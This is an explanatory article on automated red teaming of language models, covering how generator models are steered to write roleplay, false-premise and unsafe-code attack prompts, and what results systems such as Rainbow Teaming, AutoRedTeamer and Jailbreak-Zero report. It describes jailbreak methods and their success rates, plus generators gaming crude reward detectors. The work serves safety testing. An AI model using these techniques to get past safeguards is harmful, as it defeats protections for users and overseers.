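# Steering language models to write adversarial test prompts: roleplay, false premises and unsafe-code constraints

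## What does it mean to steer a model that writes attack prompts?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. For a language model, the failure is usually an unsafe answer, such as instructions for a crime, a false medical claim stated as fact, or a program with a security hole. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. According to the review, the main advantage of red teaming over a fixed benchmark is that the team can adapt its tests to the system. Red teaming by people is slow and costs money. In automated red teaming, another language model writes the test prompts.

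A model that writes attack prompts needs some instruction, even if only to write questions. Steering it means also specifying which harm the prompts should target and how. A developer might ask for prompts that place a request inside a roleplay, questions that assume something false, or coding tasks whose requirements encourage insecure code.

### The loop

A language model called the generator writes a prompt. The target, the model under test, answers it. A judge decides whether the answer was unsafe, and the generator may use that verdict to write the next prompt. Papers also call the generator the attacker or the red LM, and the judge the scorer or the classifier.

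In the loop described in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), the judge may be a language model, a fixed rule or a small classifier, depending on the test. A pattern-matching rule can find a leaked phone number, but deciding whether an answer would help someone commit fraud depends more on the answer's meaning. The loop also has a fourth role, a goal generator, which supplies the harms to target before the attacker writes anything.

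Designs vary widely in how they use the verdict. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found everything from a yes-or-no flag added afterwards to a numeric score fed back into the attack. Testers who use a flag sift the generator's output without giving it feedback. When the score is fed back, the generator can use it, along with its own prompt and the target's answer, to revise the prompt, as in a published procedure called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The score can also drive reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights to make it more likely to write prompts like the ones that worked.

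OpenAI's GPT-Red combines revision with training. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the generator can try an attack on the target, read the target's behavior and the judges' assessments, and edit the attack before submitting a final version. Training then rewards the generator for successful attacks, while the targets are trained to resist them. GPT-Red deals mainly with prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, so its results do not transfer directly to roleplay or false premises. They do show that feedback helps even without training. With an untrained generator and an equal number of queries, revising one attack step by step succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest at high query counts. Feffer and colleagues also needed revision, because their prompts failed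 as first written and they had to run PAIR on them before they had anything to measure.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually summarise a run by its attack success rate (ASR), which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. If a generator writes 40 prompts and the judge marks 6 of the answers unsafe, the ASR is 6/40, or 15%. If the same 40 requests, put plainly, draw 2 unsafe answers, or 5%, the disguise has added ten percentage points. Not all papers use the same denominator, though. Wallace and colleagues count a test scenario as a success if at least one attack on it works, which will usually give a higher figure than counting the attacks one by one.

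Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) established the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tested a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model and used Gopher itself to generate the test questions. They gave it the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and sampled continuations until they had half a million distinct questions. A smaller classifier, trained to recognise offensive replies, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, an ASR of 3.7%, although the instruction had not asked for anything offensive and only about 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive.

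They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning to provoke such replies. In the most aggressive setting, the attack success rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this mode collapse and treats it as a basic weakness of the approach, since the tests lose their variety. It is also a fair argument for steering, because a developer who learns that one trick works 40% of the time still knows little about the chatbot's other failures.

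Perez and colleagues also steered their generator. By changing a phrase in a one-line prompt, they turned general questions into requests for a phone number, a home address or an email address, and finding a prompt for a new behaviour typically took a few minutes. Of 100,000 replies to the phone-number questions, 3,206 contained a number. These prompts controlled the topic of the questions. Perez and colleagues steered the manner of asking only when they moved to whole conversations, where they prompted the generator to provoke the chatbot subtly and without being too toxic itself. Later work treated manner as equal to topic. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), for example, filled a grid with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Even so, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) remarks that earlier papers rarely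 discuss the instructions they gave their generators.

Those whole conversations are an example of multi-turn testing. Generator and target took turns, for up to eight utterances each, and the generator wrote each line in view of everything said so far. Offensive replies tended to become more common as the adversarial conversations went on, so a test that stopped after the first exchange would have missed part of the problem. In a single-turn test, the target answers one prompt with no memory of anything earlier. Such a test can still use feedback, since the generator may revise a prompt twenty times based on the target's answers, as long as each version starts a new conversation. Multi-turn testing seems to be less common. Only three of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had developed multi-turn techniques, which they regarded as closer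 to real use.

### What a prompt asks for, and how it asks

A risk category is the kind of harm requested in a prompt, such as fraud or self-harm, and a mechanism is the way the request is made. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call these "hazards" and "attacks" in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, an evaluation from the industry consortium MLCommons. They treat the two as independent, so testers can combine any mechanism with any hazard. *AgentHazard* (2026) makes the same division for models that operate a computer.

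Separating a request from the manner of asking lets researchers test the effect of the manner alone. Maple and colleagues sent 264 plain prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight open-weight models, then sent the same prompts transformed with known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The requests had not changed, so the 7.57-point increase reflects the manner of asking, at least as the judge scored the answers. The effect varied widely between models, and three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. Perhaps they recognised the jailbreaks and refused for that reason, though the benchmark's developers also allow that the models may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or that the judge erred.

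The notation of Chouldechova and colleagues puts the division compactly. Let P be a base prompt, τ a transformation of it, L the target and J a judge that returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Over n base prompts,

ASR = (1/n) · Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ ).

The base prompt P expresses what the tester wants to obtain, and the transformation τ determines how the prompt tries to obtain it. When τ leaves the prompt unchanged, the formula gives the plain rate, which was 11.08% in the MLCommons case. The judge receives the original P as well as the answer, because whether an attack worked depends on what the tester wanted. Steering by mechanism means telling the generator which family of transformations to draw τ from.

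A generator given an objective and a strategy can follow one and neglect the other. Told to write a roleplay about fraud, it may produce an excellent roleplay about something much milder, which will succeed more easily but show less about the target model's weaknesses. The training method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) guards against this by scoring each prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the objective and, separately, for compliance with the assigned strategy. It also scores fluency. It multiplies these scores, so a prompt that drifts from its objective scores close to zero however well it carries out the strategy.

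Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions affect attack success. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same generator and sent 100 prompts per version to each of five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A typical change in the kind of harm named changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the target. More specific instructions did not reliably help. For physical harm, the ASR fell from 14.6% with the vaguest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it was lowest at the middle level of detail and highest, at 22.7%, with the most specific instructions. The experiment held the attack procedure constant, so it tested steering by risk category but not by mechanism. A red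 team may miss a risk because it didn't ask for it, so the results add weight to the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

### One harmless request under three mechanisms

Take a question about baking. The request underneath is the same in every row.

| Mechanism | How the prompt might read |
|---|---|
| None | How do I convert an oven temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius? |
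| Roleplay | You are a bad-tempered pastry chef with a radio phone-in. A listener wants to know how to convert an oven temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Reply in character. |
| False premise | Since a Celsius degree is smaller than a Fahrenheit degree, how do I convert an oven temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius? |
| Code constraint | Write a function that converts an oven temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Use whole numbers throughout. |

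A roleplay prompt asks the target model to answer as a character. Playing a rude chef doesn't change the arithmetic the model explains, but the model may say things in that role that it would not say in its own voice. In an attack, the tester puts a request the model should decline inside the roleplay to see whether the model complies. A safe target declines, whether or not it stays in character.

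A false premise changes what the model is asked to accept as true, but not the speaker. For example, a question about ovens might get the relative size of Celsius and Fahrenheit degrees wrong (a Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large). The target model can give the right formula and seem helpful without correcting the error. Refusing such a question would be odd, and a sound answer corrects the premise and then helps.

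In the coding task, the constraint changes which solutions are allowed. An oven temperature of 350 °F is about 176.67 °C, and a function restricted to whole degrees cannot return that number however well the model writes it. In a security test, the task is legitimate, but the constraint rules out the secure way of writing the program or makes it awkward. A good answer might find a safe program within the constraint, or explain plainly how the constraint weakens security and decline to follow it.

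So the judge has to detect a different failure for each type of prompt: harmful compliance under roleplay, an uncorrected falsehood under a false premise, or a security flaw under a code constraint. A judge that only checked for refusals would help somewhat with roleplay but be nearly useless for the other two. A 20% ASR would also count quite different events for roleplay than for false premises.

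The division between category and mechanism fits roleplay better than it fits false premises or unsafe-code constraints. A role can be added to a request for almost any harm, and the base prompt P is already harmful without the role. A question with a false premise, or a coding task with a bad constraint, often starts from an innocent P and becomes harmful only when P is transformed. These two mechanisms also tend to produce particular harms, misinformation from false premises and vulnerable code from bad constraints. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, lists unsafe code as a harm that several families of attack can produce, including ordinary jailbreaks. On that view, the flaw in the program belongs to the risk category, and only the constraint is the mechanism.

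Real attacks are also messier than the table because testers usually combine several techniques in one jailbreak (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Some techniques carry the harmful request and could be used alone, while others only strengthen the attack. The leaderboard's taxonomy puts setting up a persona in the second group, along with appeals to false authority. Maple and colleagues classify each mixed attack by its dominant mechanism, which keeps the counting orderly. But a generator told to use roleplay may add an appeal to authority without being asked, and some of the success credited to the roleplay will then be due to the appeal.

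## How is a generator told to use a particular mechanism?

The simplest way to guide a generator is to name the mechanism. A tester writes "roleplay" in the instructions and relies on whatever the generator already associates with the word, which might be a rude chef or a villain in a thriller. A short description narrows the range of interpretations. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives each attack style a brief definition and each risk category a longer one that lists the harms it covers. A description can also specify degree, such as how blatant a false premise should be.

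*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* divides the instruction into three inputs. The first is the goal, such as getting the target to write malware. The second is a specific example of that goal. The third is a disguise method, a phrase that names the mechanism, such as claiming the request is for academic research. For the harmless oven question, the goal might be to convert a temperature, the specific example might be to convert 350 °F to Celsius, and the disguise might be a radio phone-in. A fixed template combines the three inputs, so a tester can change one and keep the others.

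The researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a plain description of each goal and asked it for 100 specific examples and 20 disguises. The procedure needs only this description, so it also works for goals that nobody has tested before. For some goals, however, the larger model's output strayed so far from the description that the generator attacked something other than what the test checked for, and the ASR was zero.

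With this guidance and no further training, Qwen3-8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, succeeded in about a third of its attempts at goals such as insults, threats and profanity. The paper includes no run without the disguise, so it is unclear how much of the three inputs' combined effect came from naming a mechanism.

### Worked examples

Worked examples show the generator what a good roleplay prompt looks like, which a description leaves it to infer. For Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a separate set of examples by hand for each of ten styles: slang, technical terms, roleplay, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. They used one template for all the risk categories, presumably because moving a prompt from fraud to terrorism is much the same task as the reverse, whereas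 styles such as slang and emotional manipulation have little in common.

This means testers have to add each new mechanism by hand. The ten styles don't include false premises or constraints on code, so a tester who wanted them would have to write examples of both and adapt the judge to match.

Including an example attack in the instructions carries a risk when the generator is being trained. In early experiments with one goal at a time, the developers of the general-purpose model found that the generator could learn to repeat the example unless the reward penalised copying. It can then score well without finding any new attacks.

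### Rewriting a stored prompt

Rainbow Teaming adds a step in which the generator rewrites an existing prompt twice, first for a new risk category and then for a new style. The prompts are stored in an archive, a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The design comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 search algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall.

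In outline, the loop runs as follows:

```
start: write prompts for the risk categories, then rewrite them in the styles

repeat 2,000 times:
    parent      <- any prompt in the archive, drawn at random
    (risk, style) <- a different cell, drawn with a bias towards weak cells

    draft       <- rewrite(parent, risk)
    candidate   <- rewrite(draft, style)
    if candidate is too similar to parent: skip to the next round

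    answer      <- target(candidate)
    if cell (risk, style) is empty:
        store candidate and answer there
    else if judge finds answer more unsafe than the stored answer:
        replace the stored prompt and answer

return the archive
```

Suppose the parent prompt comes from the cell for criminal planning and roleplay, and the destination is the cell for fraud and misspellings. The first rewrite turns the prompt into one about fraud, and the second adds misspellings. The target model answers the new prompt, and the judge compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already stored in the destination cell, then picks the more unsafe one. The judge repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because language models can favour an answer for its position, and the majority of the judgements decides which prompt wins. The winning prompt occupies the destination cell, and the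 parent stays in its original cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues had two reasons for comparing answers instead of scoring them. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Scores also have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, no later prompt can score higher. They tested their choice by replacing the judge with the score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The archive then scored better when Llama Guard evaluated it and worse when GPT-4 did, because the search had optimized for Llama Guard's score. Updates also became rare once the scores had reached their maximum.

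Llama Guard still has a part in the standard version, where its score helps to choose the destination. If F is the probability it gives that a cell's stored answer is unsafe, the search should draw that cell with a probability proportional to

exp(−F / t), with t = 0.1.

A cell at F = 0.1 is then e⁸, or roughly 3,000, times as likely to come up as a cell at F = 0.9, so the search spends most of its effort where it has not yet succeeded. (The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, which would send the search to the strongest cells, but the text describes the bias towards weak ones.)

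### How far to trust the label on a cell

Choosing a prompt's cell before writing it keeps the generator from neglecting whole categories, as it might if left to itself. It also saves Samvelyan and colleagues from having to classify each finished prompt, a step they considered error-prone. However, a prompt is placed in a roleplay cell because the generator was instructed to write roleplay, and nothing checks that it did. The judge receives only the answers, and Llama Guard's final evaluation checks whether an answer falls in the assigned risk category but not whether the prompt uses the assigned mechanism.

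Inheritance makes this worse. When the generator rewrites a parent prompt from a roleplay cell to fit a misspellings cell, the new prompt may well keep the roleplay, since adding spelling mistakes does not require removing a character. If the target then gives an unsafe answer, the archive records the success under misspellings, even if the roleplay caused it.

An experiment with the similarity filter suggests that this is a practical problem. The filter discards candidates whose wording overlaps too much with their parent's, and it removed about 24% of them. Without the filter, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, with the archive's self-BLEU, a measure of repeated wording, rising from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was putting nearly the same successful prompt into many cells. The filter reduces this copying, but it compares wording, so the same roleplay in different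 words could still pass the filter.

This inheritance also makes the search effective. Samvelyan and colleagues tested one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cells, and both did worse than the full method. Their explanation is that a prompt that works for criminal planning often needs only small changes to work for cybercrime, so each success can lead to others. In a version of the method that searched for trivia questions a model would get wrong, reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when the generator started afresh each time. Average quality was 0.91 with reuse and 0.79 without, on a scale up to 1.

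Rainbow Teaming's mixing of mechanisms therefore suits a developer who wants to find as many failures as possible. But it seriously confounds comparisons between mechanisms, so a developer cannot determine whether roleplay works better than slang by comparing the columns of a finished archive.

### What the search found

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Success rates were also 90% or more against larger versions of Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

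These success rates also cover only the prompts that survived the search. Each round processes a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a full run produces at least 32,000 candidates for 100 places. An ASR of 92% means the search eventually found a prompt that worked for about 92 of the 100 combinations. A tester who asked the same generator for a single roleplay prompt about fraud would probably have a much lower chance of success.

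The 92% success rate also depends heavily on letting the generator choose the specific harm within a category. "Fraud and scams", for example, lets it settle on whichever fraud the target model will help with. When Samvelyan and colleagues fixed 100 specific harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench, and generated 1,000 prompts in the same ten styles, the benchmark's own classifier counted only 8 prompts as successful, covering 7 behaviours. Llama Guard counted 66, covering 41 behaviours. The grid still did better than PAIR, the refinement procedure from the previous section, which used the same generator and twice as many prompts but had only 1 success by the benchmark's classifier and 14 by Llama Guard.

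Two further results limit what a developer can learn from an archive about other models or settings. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the ASR against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%, though it also made the model refuse some harmless questions. Prompts also transferred unevenly between models. They kept about half of their success rate on average, but prompts evolved against Llama 2-chat worked on Mistral 64% of the time, while those evolved against Mistral worked on Llama 2-chat only 1% of the time. Mistral was the weaker target, so the search against it did not have to find prompts that would work on a stronger model.

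The grid can use other axes. For cybersecurity, Samvelyan and colleagues crossed ten tactics from MITRE's catalogue of cyberattacks with ten bands of prompt length, so the grid had no style axis. An automated judge rated every stored prompt successful against four models, while human experts rated between 80% and 94% of them successful.

### Limits of a fixed grid

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. People choose the categories in advance and the search cannot add to them, so a mechanism missing from the list has no cell in the grid. The size of the grid also limits the number of prompts, and a 10 by 10 grid yields at most 100 per run unless each cell stores more than one. The open-ended search is poorly suited to producing a prompt for one particular behaviour, as the JailbreakBench result shows. They regard this last limit as a partial safeguard against misuse.

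Each round takes two calls to the generator, one to the target and four to the judge, which makes 14,000 calls over 2,000 rounds. Each call handles a whole batch of prompts. A run typically took about two days on a cluster where the researchers had access to between 128 and 256 A100 processors. A judge model that could compare two answers reliably in one attempt would reduce the seven calls per round to four.

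Later work loosens the grid. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) keeps the cells but labels them by strategy and text encoding, and it searches over strategies instead of rewording individual prompts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) has no predefined grid and groups prompts by the compatibility of their text. This avoids the problem of missing categories, but without labels the tester can't ask for roleplay in particular.

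### Reusing the grid for safety training

Successful attacks can also be used to train the target model to resist them. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives. On the 300 prompts from the other three, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the whole search again on the trained model, the ASR reached 39%. The 39% figure is more informative because the new search could adapt to the model's new defences, while the held-out prompts came from the same search as the training prompts. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that the method had helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

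Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used the grid in training a model to reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. They kept the ten risk categories and added two styles, gibberish and code. In the code style, the harmful request itself is written as a program, which is different from an unsafe-code constraint.

| | Samvelyan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
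|---|---|---|
| Risk categories × styles | 10 × 10 | 10 × 12 |
| Cells, and so prompts per run | 100 | 120 |
| Search steps per run | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps per cell, on average | 20 | about 8 |

Each run produced 120 prompts, so Kim and colleagues needed seven runs to collect 800. They ran the search against their own model, a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 that had already had a light first round of training, to find prompts it was vulnerable to. Even the shorter search, of 1,000 steps, raised success rates across the grid.

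The 800 prompts made up 40% of a pool of 2,000 harmful prompts, and the rest came from two existing datasets. For reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones, because a model trained only on harmful prompts learned to refuse nearly everything, including a question about how to shoot a goal in football. The finished model struck a better balance between safety and unnecessary refusals than the alternatives they compared it with. It is hard to say how much the grid contributed to that result, since it supplied one ingredient among several. The grid did spread its prompts evenly, giving fraud in slang as many places in a run as terrorism in roleplay, even if one is much easier to find than the other.

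### Training the generator to follow a label

Training changes the generator's weights, unlike names, examples and rewriting. The most direct approach would be to collect prompts, label each with its goal and mechanism, and train the generator to write such a prompt when given both labels. Recent systems instead have the generator write its own prompts for a given pair of labels and use reinforcement learning to reward the good ones.

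Wang and colleagues assign the generator a risk category and a style, such as violent crimes and roleplay. There are 14 categories, and the styles come from an enlarged version of Rainbow Teaming's list. The reward depends on whether the prompt matches the assigned category and style and whether the target's answer is unsafe. They keep the best prompts for each pair in a grid and train the generator on them again, so rare combinations stay in the training data. They also train several generators with different specialties instead of one that must cover every combination.

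The aim is to avoid mode collapse without going back to an untrained generator, whose prompts are varied but seldom work. Wang and colleagues report that their method covered 27.63% more of the combinations of category and style than earlier training methods. They tested it on targets from GPT-2 to GPT-5-Chat. The comparison favours their approach, because the earlier methods were designed to vary wording rather than to cover these combinations. But a tester who wants prompts under specific labels needs that coverage.

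The general-purpose model is instead meant to write attacks for goals that were absent from training. Its developers trained Qwen3-8B on 36,220 combinations of goal, specific example and disguise, built from 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive language. For each goal, the larger model also wrote five yes-or-no questions for a judge to use in assessing the target's answer. A successful attack received a reward of 1, a failed one received 0, and output too badly formatted to contain a readable attack received −0.2.

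They then tried six new goals, all technical, including malware, code that imports nonexistent software packages, and raw control sequences that can interfere with a user's terminal.

| Generator | ASR on the 15 training goals | ASR on the 6 new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 85% | 29.35% |

Both rows use the same detailed inputs, so the difference between them comes from training. Training adds 51 percentage points on familiar goals and about 8 on new ones. Some skill evidently carries over from eliciting insults to eliciting bad code, but most of the gain does not. Another trained version reached 37.8% on the new goals, but the developers' validation test had not selected it as the best. Longer training helped with the familiar goals, while success on some new ones peaked earlier, which suggests that the generator was beginning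 to specialise in the goals it had practised.

The two columns are not directly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals, while garak, an open-source testing tool, judged the new ones with pattern-matching detectors. Some of these detectors are crude. The malware detector checks only whether the answer contains code, since whether a program is malicious depends on who runs it and why. It therefore counts some harmless scripts as successes, and it missed real code in languages such as PowerShell. In the early single-goal experiments, which used such a detector as the reward, the generator learned that a vague request for a security script was enough to earn the reward. The developers saw little of this after they switched to varied inputs and written questions. All results come from a single training run per setting.

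The general-purpose model's reward does not depend on whether an attack uses the requested disguise, unlike the rewards in *Learning to Attack and Defend* and in the work of Wang and colleagues. A successful attack that ignores the disguise still earns the full 1. The developers did not measure how often the trained generator used the disguise it was given, but in the samples they read it tended to do so, often adding a roleplay. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied, on average, than those from the untrained generator. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and ruined others.

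## Do named mechanisms find more failures than a generator left free?

A developer who gives a generator a list of mechanisms knows afterwards which ones were tested. If the list includes roleplay and no roleplay prompt worked, the developer knows that roleplay was tried and failed, whereas a generator without a list may never have written a roleplay prompt. A list also lets the developer run the same mechanisms against the next version of a model and see which success rates have changed.

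One argument against listing mechanisms is that the test then finds only the kinds of failure its designers already knew about, as with Rainbow Teaming's fixed grid. Guidance may also waste attempts, since a generator told to use misspellings must use them even where a plain question would have exposed a failure.

A clean experiment would test one generator with and without a list of mechanisms, keeping the harms, targets and number of attempts the same. Most of the evidence comes from complete systems that differ in several ways at once.

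### Choosing from a list

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses attacks from a library based on their past performance. The library starts with four attacks devised by people, including PAIR and a jailbreak prompt written by a well-known expert. One language-model agent adds to the library by searching for recent papers on jailbreaks, scoring them for novelty and reported success, and writing code for the promising methods and for new combinations of their ideas. If an attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of a set of trial prompts, the agent revises it.

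A second agent runs the tests. For each test prompt, it looks up similar past cases and the attacks that worked on them, along with each attack's success rate and cost so far. It then picks an attack, applies it, and can add others if the first one fails. A separate check replaces prompts that have drifted from the original harm.

The paper claims a 20% higher attack success rate than existing approaches against Llama-3.1-70B, with 46% less computation. The test used 240 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. The existing approaches included TAP, which is a branching version of PAIR, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies over a long preparatory run.

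| Method | Queries per prompt, Llama-3.1-70B | ASR, Llama-3.1-70B | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 26 | 60% | 53% | 4% |
| TAP | 762 | 60% | 66% | 5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 8 | 67% | 76% | 2% |
| Expert's prompt alone | – | 63% | 37% | 14% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 14 | 82% | 69% | 28% |

Zhou and colleagues don't name the baseline for either figure. The 46% matches a comparison with PAIR, since AutoRedTeamer's 14 queries are 46% fewer than PAIR's 26. The 20% could refer to several baselines. AutoRedTeamer is 22 percentage points ahead of PAIR and TAP, 19 ahead of the expert's prompt, and 15 ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo. That 15-point lead is a relative gain of 22%. AutoDAN-Turbo did better than AutoRedTeamer against GPT-4o.

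AutoRedTeamer saves only queries. The count leaves out 82 queries used to extend the library, but these add only about a third of a query to each of the 240 prompts. Running time is a bigger drawback, at 4 hours 25 minutes on Llama-3.1-70B compared with 1 hour 36 minutes for PAIR.

Zhou and colleagues also tested different ways of choosing attacks against GPT-4o. The ASR was 69% when the agent used its memory of past results, 43% when it chose without that memory, and 12% when the system chose at random. The expert's prompt on its own scored 37%, so choosing at random from the library did much worse than using one good attack from it. The size of the library mattered less, since against Llama-3.1-70B the system scored 75% with only the attacks devised by people and 82% with the full library.

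One fixed pair of attacks, applied to every request, reached 83% against Llama-3.1-70B, about the same as the full system. Zhou and colleagues chose that pair because it had done well on the same benchmark, which inflates the figure. Still, the memory may be useful mainly for finding a strong combination, and less for fitting an attack to each request.

Choosing attack strategies at random worked far better than having a language model plan the choice in a study of models that read both text and images. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine six strategies per attack from a list of 30 and allow up to ten queries per request. They compared the two methods on the August 2025 version of GPT-5, using 50 requests about illegal activities.

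| Choice of strategies | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 94% | 3.24 |
| Planned | 100% | 1.90 |

The gap in ASR is three requests out of 50. If the two methods were equally good, three failures would all fall in the same arm about a quarter of the time. The planned arm also succeeded on every request, so the result can't show how much planning helps. A harder target or a lower query limit would separate the methods more clearly.

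The query counts are more informative. Planning used 41% fewer queries, and the random arm's three failures don't fully explain the difference, because even if each used all ten queries, that arm still averaged about 2.8 on the requests where it succeeded. Planning therefore seems to have made success quicker but not much more likely. The comparison doesn't test a free generator, since both arms drew on the same 30 strategies.

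It isn't clear why random choice failed so badly in one system and worked in the other. Zhao and colleagues have a language model write the text using all the chosen text strategies together. AutoRedTeamer instead applies separate attacks in sequence, and a bad sequence could garble the request. Neither paper tests whether this explains the difference.

Over the whole evaluation on GPT-5, the planner never chose six of the 30 strategies and chose another six fewer than ten times each, while it chose the most used strategy 692 times. This is sensible if the goal is to succeed quickly, but a developer who needs a result for every known mechanism can't leave the choice to such a planner.

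### Leaving the mechanism to the generator

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator a policy defining a class of harm, without a list of named mechanisms, and leaves it to find its own way past the target's safeguards. The 14 policies come from Llama Guard. The generator, Gemma 3 27B, writes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts without revising any. A smaller open model stands in for the target and answers each prompt five times, and the system keeps only the prompts for which all five answers are unsafe.

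To compare the method with earlier ones, Hu and colleagues replaced the policies with 200 specific behaviours from HarmBench. For each behaviour, the generator wrote 1,000 prompts, two stand-in models ranked them, and the 30 top-ranked prompts went to the target. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of behaviours against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are not directly comparable with AutoRedTeamer's because the requests and the number of attempts differ.

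Hu and colleagues then ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo with the same generator and the same number of calls to it. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 92.0% of behaviours, AutoDAN-Turbo on 37.5% and PAIR on 28.0%. Both of these other methods rely on strategies devised by people, but they also refine prompts step by step, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The result also conflicts with the GPT-Red experiment, in which step-by-step revision beat independent attempts, possibly because Jailbreak-Zero first ranks its prompts on stand-in models, whose ten answers per prompt aren't counted as generator calls.

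A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to a clean test. They kept their sampling method but replaced their instructions with PAIR's, which contain human strategies.

| Generator | Instructions | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No human strategies | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | PAIR's | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | No human strategies | 82.0% | 30.5% |
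| Vicuna 13B | PAIR's | 80.5% | 33.0% |

The instructions changed the outcome for at most five behaviours in 200, and not in a consistent direction. Success rates for Gemma were near the maximum, but those for Vicuna, an older and weaker model, left plenty of room for a difference to show. The choice of generator made a much larger difference. These results are decent evidence that a list of strategies adds little when a generator gets 1,000 attempts at each behaviour. The ASR doesn't show whether the two sets of instructions found the same kinds of failure, because it counts only whether each behaviour was elicited.

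A free generator may also end up using familiar mechanisms. Hu and colleagues had another language model summarise the strategies behind successful prompts, and their published examples include fictional pretexts and requests presented as historical analysis. Both resemble styles on Rainbow Teaming's handwritten list. This may be because a language model's training data probably includes a good deal of text about jailbreaks.

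The near-perfect scores don't hold for newer targets. The same method succeeded on 70.5% of behaviours against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 64.0% against a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and 23.0% against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A list of strategies might matter more against these models, but Hu and colleagues report results from swapping the instructions only for the two older models.

### Success, diversity and fidelity

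Because a high ASR can come from one trick repeated, Hu and colleagues add three measures for prompts written from policies. In their English-language tests, with P policies, these are

Coverage = (1/P) · Σ 1(xₚ > N)

Diversity = (1/P) · Σ nₚ

Fidelity = (1/P) · Σ (PPL_real / PPLₚ).

Here xₚ is the number of distinct successful prompts for policy p, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold N is 1,000 for every 10,000 prompts written, so the generator covers a policy if more than 10% of its prompts are distinct successes. Two prompts count as distinct if they share little wording. nₚ is the estimated number of topics among up to 1,000 of the successes, which software groups by meaning.

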